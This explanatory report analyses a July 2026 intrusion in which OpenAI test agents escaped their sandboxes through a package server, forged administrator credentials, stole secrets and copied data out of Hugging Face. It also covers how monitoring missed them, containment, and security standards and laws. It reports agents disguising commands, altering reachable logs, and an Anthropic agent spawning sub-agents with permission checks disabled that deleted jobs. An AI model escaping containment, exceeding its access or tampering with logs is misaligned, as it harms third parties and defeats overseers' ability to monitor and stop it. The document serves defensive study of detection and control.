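Agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face production machine early on Saturday 11 July. They ran their first command on a production machine that afternoon, and within 13 hours they had administrator rights in several clusters. Hugging Face cut off their network access on Monday 13 July. The last agent action it recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day, so the agents had been inside its systems for about two and a half days.

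Hugging Face's language-model triage system detected the attack but did not raise an urgent alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests that staff began to respond on Monday.

Accounts of this failure differ. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes it to a lack of correlation between separate signals during the attack. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, and Cato Networks (2026) both write that the system did connect the signals but assigned the result too low a severity. Their version fits better with Hugging Face's statement that correlation revealed the compromise.

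Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This fixes the delay only if the system rates an attack as severe. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the agents' individual probes fell below the thresholds for escalation. A system that rates each probe separately could underrate a similar attack again. Raising the severity as different kinds of weak signal accumulate on the same machine or account would work better.

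Alerts on traffic volume would probably have helped little. The largest stolen file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, less than a two-thousandth the size of a two-terabyte checkpoint. The agents also sent commands and results through ordinary public websites, including Hugging Face's own, so checking traffic against a list of suspicious addresses would have missed much of it.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

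During its response, Hugging Face obtained logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. It matched them with its own records and recovered about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as explaining that most of these actions failed and that the successful ones were hidden among them.

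| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity, as noze describes it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving into Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on internal systems |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and trying to keep access |

The agents averaged one action every 11 seconds on 11 July. Failed actions on this scale should make an intrusion easier to notice, because refused requests often leave a record. But they also make it harder to work out what the intruder achieved, which responders need to know to decide how urgent an alert is and which credentials to cancel.

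Hugging Face also ran language models over the logs, and says this did in hours what would normally take days. It first tried commercial models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but they blocked many of the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

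The agents had split and encrypted much of the data they stole, so a plain search of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered by working out the encryption. A company in this position should cancel every credential that an intruder could have reached, without waiting to find each one in a log.

AI-assisted reconstruction can also go wrong. METR's team relied heavily on AI agents to read its transcripts and said the agents were often unreliable. SANS reports that the attacking agents left harmless test code that responders could not distinguish from real hacking tools, so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding was expensive, but it meant responders didn't have to interpret every trace correctly.

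### The alert of 19 July

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had described an attack by AI agents working from many short-lived sandboxes, which gave any company running such agents reason to search its own records. OpenAI found the connection only after another alert.

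At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the accounts and permissions that Artifactory used. Agents had first forged administrator credentials for the Artifactory server six days earlier. The intrusion continued while responders investigated the alert.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to list and read 956 stored secrets |
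| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that hosts Artifactory |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

The first attempt to stop the tests came about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, a thief with an uncapped 10-gigabit connection could have sent out a two-terabyte checkpoint 12 times. The 956 secrets also included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. A hostile intruder might have been able to use those credentials to interfere with the sensors, depending on what they allowed.

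The delay may have had causes other than carelessness by the responders. The alert concerned Artifactory's permissions, and they had to work out which of OpenAI's many research jobs was causing it. It was also 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had come at weekends too, although OpenAI has not said whether this affected its response.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

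### Containment and the model's weights

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 areas of Artifactory the models had used for messages. It then blocked ExploitGym completely, cut the sandboxes' outside connections and began rebuilding the affected cluster. Later it removed Artifactory from the sandbox system.

OpenAI also restricted access to the weights of the research model. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the copies from their original locations and began changing the checkpoints' encryption keys. The immediate purpose was to stop staff and automated jobs from running the model, but fewer copies and new keys also make theft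 harder.

On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another little-used checkpoint from the same family. RAND had warned about forgotten copies like this. OpenAI had meant to lock the checkpoint but needed six more days to find it, even after a serious incident and with the whole company involved. A complete register of checkpoints would have made the lockdown faster, and it would also give the security team a list of files to monitor for theft.

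### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is adding host sensors and setting a common standard for monitoring logins, networks and administrative commands across its research systems. It is also adding deception-based tripwires, which work like the honeytokens described earlier. These seem well suited to catching agents that test the credentials they find and share them with hundreds of other agents. Automated probers will regularly try to break the security controls, so that staff can find broken ones before an intruder does.

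The largest change is that OpenAI now monitors models' reasoning and actions during the training and testing of its frontier models. It plans to eventually cover every job in which a model can use tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system finds something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the staff can stop the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

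OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about their plans, but OpenAI made it after learning what had happened and using that knowledge to improve its search for similar behaviour. OpenAI has not published the system's false positive rate, so it's unclear how many false alarms the team would also have had to handle. The port sweep also showed that paging the team early does not guarantee that the agents will be stopped early.

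Monitoring of this kind also depends on accurate transcripts. METR found that agents had disguised some commands as others in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both findings could be true if a log correctly recorded the command an agent typed while the machine ran something else. In its summary of the investigation, Redwood Research says agents changed some logs they could reach, but it did not see them alter the original records. Host sensors are a useful check because they can record what the machine actually ran.

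### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found the first three intrusions by Claude models described in the previous section. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards, so most of the evidence went unread. It has since added real-time monitoring to its cybersecurity tests and asked outside testers to do the same when they run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

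### When an alert should stop a test

In June, OpenAI's test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff are expected to pause a test unless they can show the alert is false. If OpenAI had applied this rule on 19 July and paged staff at once, they would have had to pause the activity by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. That assumes staff could have identified the right test in time. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt every test of a given type, which would make a timely pause easier.

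The new rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June. Responders could have called the port sweep a false alarm because they knew which test had caused it. The rule therefore needs to define a false alarm as activity that stayed within the limits of the test, whatever its cause. OpenAI is working on triggers of this kind, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumventing another organisation's security.

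Anthropic relies less on staff judgement. Its classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it can run, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than a 30-minute review, and false alarms do little harm in testing. If the classifier wrongly stopped one in a thousand of 30,000 test runs, staff would have to repeat 30. The same error rate would be harder to accept in a service that customers rely on.

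Automatic stops also don't rely on human reviewers, who sometimes dismiss correct warnings as false positives, as Anthropic found when it checked how it had handled faulty training environments. OpenAI plans something similar to Anthropic's approach as a backup and is building a system to end tests if the people it pages don't respond within a short time.

Repeated alerts about the same system should carry more weight than unrelated ones. The events of late May, 27 June and 5 July all centred on Artifactory, but different people handled them, and no one with authority over the tests seems to have connected them. A simple remedy is to send the second alert about any shared server to a senior responder, along with the notes from the first. SANS recommends giving each agent a named human owner and deciding in advance who can shut it down.

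Hatagale suggests that companies test their escalation rules by replaying the actions Hugging Face recovered from this attack and noting which one first triggers an alert. About 4,900 of the 17,600 actions came before 11 July, when the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems, so a monitor on those systems would have had little chance to react before then. An alert soon after the agents entered would leave time to protect most of the credentials, while one after 16,500 actions would arrive on the last day. Companies should also run the same rules on their ordinary research traffic, because staff will soon ignore a rule that pages them every hour, even if it stops this attack.

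## What security standards say about detecting theft

After the July intrusion, OpenAI decided to plant tripwires and to run automated attempts to break its own controls. RAND's 2024 benchmarks for what a company would need at each security level had already included both kinds of measure. The benchmarks are voluntary, and RAND describes them as a rough guide to inform a security team's judgement, not replace it. Later documents build on the benchmarks or on the US government's general catalogue of security controls.

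### From an access log to exfiltration tests

At SL1, the company logs which account opened the weights and when. The security team may be one person, who searches the log after a break-in to work out what happened.

At SL2, the log must also cover anyone who changes the code or settings that protect the weights, and the company must keep it in append-only storage. The company also has to prevent unapproved copies of the weights or regularly search its network for them, and have qualified responders on call day and night. But at this level RAND doesn't yet ask for a program that looks for unusual access to the weights, so a company could have a complete record of a theft that nobody noticed, as Google had of Ding's uploads.

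Most of the detection measures begin at SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. Programs look for jumps in traffic, unusually long connections and model answers full of unreadable text. They total each user's activity over many short sessions, and all users' activity over the same period, so that a thief can't hide by splitting the work among accounts. People review a sample of the traffic in both directions. The company also keeps a clean, read-only copy of its security software and often compares it with the software in use. A difference may be a mistake or a sign that an intruder has tampered with the monitoring.

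SL3 also introduces an insider threat programme. Everyone goes through a background check, and people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. No more than 20 people may make copies of the weights. Staff learn how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND supports this with a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The study covers only thieves who were caught, so the share may be lower among those who were not.

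Decoys also first appear at SL3. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can access, with an alert if anyone opens the files. It also suggests that most employees should not know which decoys exist. RAND adds that many experts think honeypots are ineffective, but does not give their reasons. The experiments described earlier give some reason for more optimism, at least about intruders who explore widely. The poor security could also give the decoy away, because a skilled intruder may wonder why a company left its most valuable file unprotected.

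At SL4, the company has to be able to explain all communication with the systems that hold the weights. It lists a small set of well-understood activities, and anything else raises an alert. Once analysts understand the new activity, they either add it to the list or treat it as a breach. The company sends the monitoring logs to a separate network through a *data diode*, a device that physically passes data in only one direction, so an intruder on the monitored systems can't edit them afterwards. It also adds better decoys and monitoring systems that most employees can't see. For people with direct access to the weights, RAND recommends a programme like the one the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons.

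SL4 also adds exfiltration tests. The company places software inside the protected area that continually tries to copy itself and contact an outside address, while a team of people looks for less obvious ways out. If a test gets through, the company has found a hole in its defences. A failed attempt should still set off an alert, and if it doesn't, the monitoring is broken.

Running these measures takes a security team of perhaps one person at SL1, at least two dozen people at SL3 (or 5% of the company's staff, if that is more), and about 100 at SL4.

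SL5 keeps all of this but adds little new monitoring. Inspectors check devices about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables, and nobody works on the system alone. Most of the other additions are preventive, such as completely isolated networks and specially built hardware.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. They also agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones contributed most to security. A company therefore can't use the benchmarks to work out how much detection it gains by moving up a level. If Thiergart's 2025 estimate was right and most frontier companies were only just finishing SL2, many had not yet implemented the level where most detection measures begin.

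### Know-how has no single file to watch

Most of these measures depend on knowing where the weights are. Research know-how has no single location, and a visitor may pick up a valuable technique by seeing a screen. In their July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain research know-how and define five *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. A company first protects its weights and then adds the measures for know-how, though it may choose a lower level for know-how than for weights.

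By stealing the latest methods, a rival a year behind could save nearly two-thirds of its computing. This figure follows from an estimate, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

The people they consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee or exploiting careless procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees may also give away a technique by accident in a conference talk or at a party, which no access log would record.

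The study's main remedy is *compartmentalisation*, dividing know-how so that few people have all of it. This mainly prevents theft, but it should also help detect it. When 400 researchers can open a design document, one more reader doesn't stand out. If access is limited to 20, an attempt by anyone else fails and leaves a record, and an investigator who later learns of a leak can start with those 20 people. Compartments also make it harder for colleagues to help one another, which is a serious drawback in research.

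Formal document classification and an insider threat programme begin at ISL3. A filter on outgoing data can search for the classification labels, although Ding got past Google's filter by pasting text into new files. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might restrict researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some of these measures could take years to prepare and need government support.

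The first sign of a loss is sometimes a rival's product or paper that uses the same technique. This is weak evidence, because researchers often have the same idea independently. A company could find out more by putting a harmless false detail in each compartment's documents, as Anthropic could have done with model names in the Mythos case. It would have to be something a thief would copy but an independent researcher would not invent.

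### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues therefore limited their March 2026 draft, version 0.1, to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They say SL5 will need many other controls, which they plan to cover in future versions.

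The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. At the lowest two, the company audits accounts and periodically checks criminal records. At the highest, which covers people entrusted with the weights, it intensively monitors what they do on restricted systems. The company can suspend a person's access if it sees signs of risk. It repeats its vetting every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Both intervals are longer than in RAND's SL3, where screening happens every six months, though the continuous monitoring may make up for some of the difference. A separate document sets out the monitoring techniques and the thresholds for action.

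Privacy laws could limit this monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether it is feasible in states where those laws are strict, including California. The question is important because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

The physical alarms follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Staff must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved locked containers. Copying two terabytes to a portable drive at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes, so staff responding within either limit could interrupt it. Pulling out a drive that already holds the weights takes seconds, and then the company has to depend on encryption and on stopping the thief at the exit.

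The draft's *tamper-evident logging* covers only *attestation*, in which an AI chip uses a key built into its hardware to prove which software it is running. The company checks these proofs continuously and records them in a log that reveals any alteration. This could expose a chip running altered software, but not an authorised program reading a checkpoint for an unauthorised person.

Thiergart and colleagues also adopt a US government requirement for exfiltration tests but let each company decide how often to run them. One test a year would satisfy the wording, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for continual automated tests. The draft also mentions steganography checks and traffic analysis but gives little detail. It classes an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider but includes no measures specific to that threat.

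The March draft contains no decoys or canaries. Thiergart and colleagues updated an online edition on 4 June 2026, but it is still version 0.1 and, like the March draft, lists 43 controls in ten families, so the update probably did not add a control for decoys. The task force may have left decoys out because its list covers measures that take years, and a company can plant a decoy in an afternoon. But a company that treated the draft as complete would miss one of the easiest detection measures to set up.

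### Four controls from NIST

The draft is an *overlay*, a set of additions to an existing catalogue of security controls. The catalogue is SP 800-53, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. Four of its controls are especially relevant to stolen weights.

*SI-4, system monitoring*, covers most of the work described in the section on access records. Under this control, an organisation monitors for attacks and unauthorised connections, places sensors where they will collect the most useful information, analyses the results, and gets legal advice on its monitoring. SI-4 doesn't specify which files to watch or how many false alarms are acceptable, so a company could monitor its office laptops thoroughly and still have no log of checkpoint reads.

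Under *SC-26 (decoys)*, an organisation adds components meant to attract attacks so that it can detect, divert and study them. A fake checkpoint or model endpoint would qualify. NIST warns that decoys need isolation, because an attacker who takes one over might use it to reach real systems.

*SI-20, tainting*, means planting something in data that will later reveal that the data was stolen. NIST's simplest example is a false email address in a customer database. If a message arrives at that address, someone has probably taken the database. NVIDIA's pickle canary and the label that Brown and colleagues hid in model weights are also forms of tainting.

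*SC-7(10), prevention of exfiltration*, is an optional addition to SC-7, the control for network boundaries. It requires the organisation to prevent data from leaving without permission and to test whether someone could get data out. NIST suggests watching for regular signals from infected machines to an attacker's server, comparing traffic with its expected volume and type, and looking for hidden messages.

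NIST also publishes *baselines*, standard selections of controls for systems of low, moderate and high importance. All three include SI-4, but none includes SC-26 or SI-20. A company can therefore meet the high baseline without using decoys. The SL5 task force plans to build its full standard on existing government baselines, so it may have to add decoys separately.

### Guidance written for AI

In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays that would adapt its catalogue of security controls to five uses of AI, including the development of AI systems. That December it published a separate draft that applies its broader cybersecurity framework to AI, and it took comments until 30 January 2026. Melissa Ruzzi of the software security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the draft had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. Companies need such guidance because of attacks like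 the July intrusion, in which hundreds of agents worked together.

In April 2024, security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance advising organisations to keep weights in a separate, highly restricted area, log a model's inputs and outputs, and look for attempts to extract data through repeated questions. This is sound advice for a company that runs someone else's model, but it is much less detailed than RAND's benchmarks.

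Under the UK government's voluntary code of practice, published in January 2025, operators should log what systems and users do and search the logs for anomalies and breaches. According to Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the code is the basis for an international standard from the European body ETSI.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, gives the most specific advice on canaries and AI. Its *Input threats* lists the use of a honeypot or canary "with no legitimate path" as a sign that AI agents are secretly working together. Other signs are agents that suddenly start communicating and agents that each collect part of a restricted dataset. OWASP recommends automatically isolating the suspected agents until someone has reviewed the case. These signs fit the July intrusion well, but the guidance covers how agents behave,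 not how to protect weights.

| Document | Date | Status | Main monitoring demands | Names decoys or canaries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, revision 5 | September 2020 | Required for US federal systems, voluntary for most companies | System monitoring and exfiltration tests | Yes, in SC-26 and SI-20 |
| RAND, weights | 2024 | Voluntary benchmarks | An access log at SL1, rising to alerts on all unfamiliar traffic at SL4 | Yes, from SL3 |
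| UK code of practice | January 2025 | Voluntary | Logs of system and user actions, with searches for anomalies | No |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 draft | March 2026, updated June | Draft 0.1 | Graded staff monitoring, physical alarms and exfiltration tests | No |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, know-how | July 2026 | Voluntary framework | An insider threat programme from ISL3 | Not among its key findings |
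| OWASP | Undated | Voluntary guidance | Comparison of activity across AI agents | Yes, for agents |

### Prevention and detection against states

Thiergart and colleagues want their main barrier, the cap on outgoing data, to work even if nobody notices the attack. This seems the right priority against the most capable states, because a company relying on detection would have to recognise methods it has never seen.

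Preventive hardware also takes longer to obtain, because chip makers need years to design new security features, while a security team can write an alert rule in a day. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that, on the current path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before companies reach SL5. Some proposed remedies therefore involve governments. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the US government should treat these companies' security as its own responsibility.

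*AI Security Priorities* also favours hardware that protects the weights, because it would leave attackers far fewer ways in, but this technology is still immature. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

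The main objection to relying on prevention is that a barrier can fail unnoticed. In two cases, people kept trusting a barrier that no longer worked. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents got out through a package server. Anthropic's evaluation partner wrongly believed its test environment was offline.

RAND's answer to such failures is to have several independent layers of defence, each strong enough to protect the weights by itself. It recommends two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failing in any year. If nobody notices the failures, the chance that a given layer has failed after three years is

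1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The chance that two independent layers have both failed is 0.27², or about 7%, and for four layers it is about 0.5%. If the company tests two layers every month and immediately repairs any that have failed, the weights are exposed only when both fail in the same month. The chance of that happening at some point in the three years is about 0.3%. Two layers tested monthly are therefore slightly safer than four untested layers.

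This calculation makes testing look more effective than it is, because real failures are not random. A state would try to break every layer at once, and a test can only find weaknesses that the testers have thought of. Still, the calculation shows why even a company that puts prevention first needs to check that its barriers work.

Good prevention also makes detection easier. A weight enclave permits almost no connections, so a single unexpected attempt deserves an immediate response. This largely removes the base-rate problem found in an ordinary research network, where thousands of outside connections a day are harmless. RAND makes a similar point about simplified devices, which produce less background noise and let analysts investigate anything unexpected.

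For a company with a limited budget, how long protections take to arrive matters more than the sequence in which it buys them. It should order secure chips and buildings early because they take years. Exfiltration tests and decoys don't depend on them, so the company can start both while its weights are still on ordinary servers.

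## What AI companies have committed to and what laws require

Alongside voluntary standards such as RAND's benchmarks, AI companies publish their own safety frameworks, which describe how they will protect their most capable models. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework.

### Anthropic

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry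 recommendations unilaterally, because it fears that less careful competitors would then set the pace.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
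| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Central logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats, plus long-term security research | Roughly SL4, plus controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the first threshold. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second.

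ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminals and corporate spies, not states that target Anthropic. Anthropic also excludes from the threat model about ten other groups with state-level resources, as well as "sophisticated insiders", which covers everyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An employee who handles checkpoints at work is therefore excluded, even without any special skill.

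Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. It reasoned that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees were capable of theft. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons but weaker for a state that wants a rival's technology, since one cooperative employee could be enough to steal it.

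Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the August edition that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new zero-day attacks. It also warned that theft becomes more attractive as companies close easier routes, such as distillation.

Anthropic has been more specific about decoys than most companies, but only in non-binding plans. Those plans, described in October 2024, covered honeypots, "including fake model weights", and automated detection of access to critical assets (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's February 2026 list of ten notable security controls includes central monitoring with automated anomaly detection but no decoys, though the company may have some and prefer not to mention them. Another control on the list rejects sensitive operations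 from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials. A rejected attempt with valid credentials could also serve as an alert, because it suggests that someone has stolen them.

The August report gives figures for Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use. One monitor reads all the extended reasoning from common agent software. Another checks 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in that last category.

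If the monitor samples requests at random, the chance that it reads at least one of an agent's n requests is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

This comes to about 18% for 100 requests and 86% for 1,000. Even then, the monitor has to recognise that what it reads is a problem.

Some AI use at Anthropic has escaped monitoring completely. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents from the deletions. It believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

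Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of keeping central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Anthropic calls its targets public goals, not hard commitments. Its *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company considered pilots of continuous staff vetting and of behavioural baselines that adapt as people's work changes, but chose two other projects at the time. These were a prototype of a highly isolated research environment and a way to verify which weights produced an answer. For the second, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one harmless fault.

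Anthropic does most of the checking itself. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer approve each risk report, and at least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not how well they worked. Anthropic has to get a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. It had not done so for the August report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

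### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI requires security controls for a model that reaches High in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

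OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI says that it encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, keeps detailed logs, monitors continuously, screens staff and looks for anomalous activity. The framework doesn't name the attackers these measures should stop, set any detection target or mention decoys, although OpenAI decided to add tripwires after the July intrusion.

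OpenAI also uses outside assessments, including penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), SOC 2 audits and ISO 27001 certification. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are general company security standards, so an auditor can confirm that OpenAI reviews its access logs without finding out whether the company would notice a slow theft of weights.

A written control can also differ from practice. OpenAI's framework (2026), published on 28 May, describes model execution as "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". By 26 May, OpenAI's agents were already using the package server to get around those restrictions.

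Both companies have since addressed the security of outside testers. Anthropic has set security requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking, and partners must meet them before they start. OpenAI planned to recommend controls to its testing partners, which is weaker unless it refuses access to those that don't comply.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

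METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, including the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2025. The framework recommends a RAND security level for each capability threshold, with about SL2 for several kinds of misuse, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Because RAND defines the attackers at each level, outsiders can understand Google DeepMind's security goals more easily than OpenAI's, which are described in general terms. But these levels are recommendations for the industry, and whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on what other developers do.

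In its 2025 framework, xAI set out to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. Under its own 2025 framework, Meta gives only a small number of experts access to its riskiest models and protects those models from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition leaves Meta a lot of discretion. Neither company appears to have promised to use decoys or to have outsiders regularly test whether it would detect a theft.

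None of the twelve policies METR reviewed comes from a company in mainland China. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework that also covers model security. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so theft of the weights matters mainly before release. Their training methods and unreleased checkpoints are still worth protecting.

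### What the EU and US states require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections don't cover many insiders, so it is unclear whether they would satisfy the code on their own.

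The code also calls for a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. OpenAI could have used such a register when it searched for restricted checkpoints in July. The headings in OpenAI's table of security measures closely match those in the code.

California's SB 53 places its fullest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the law, they must also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework before the law took effect.

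SB 53 holds a company to what it has written but doesn't set a standard for how well it must detect theft, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. A company that promises to investigate every unexpected read of a checkpoint within an hour could be fined for taking two, but it would run much less risk of a fine if it promised only "continuous monitoring".

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster described SB 315 in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

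### When stolen weights count as an incident

SB 53 requires companies to report unauthorised access to model weights, changes to them or their exfiltration only if this "results in death or bodily injury". If a state stole a company's best model and no one was hurt as a result, the company would have no duty to report the theft under this law. Some summaries, such as eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, list weight leaks as reportable without mentioning this condition.

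New York's original RAISE Act, passed in 2025, would have covered thefts of weights that showed an increased risk of serious harm. The state then agreed to bring the act closer to California's law, so it probably no longer covers a theft that injures no one. The same may be true in Illinois.

The EU code is much stricter. It treats exfiltration of weights, including by the model itself, as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured.

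| Law | Deadline for a first report | Is theft alone reportable? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Probably not | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

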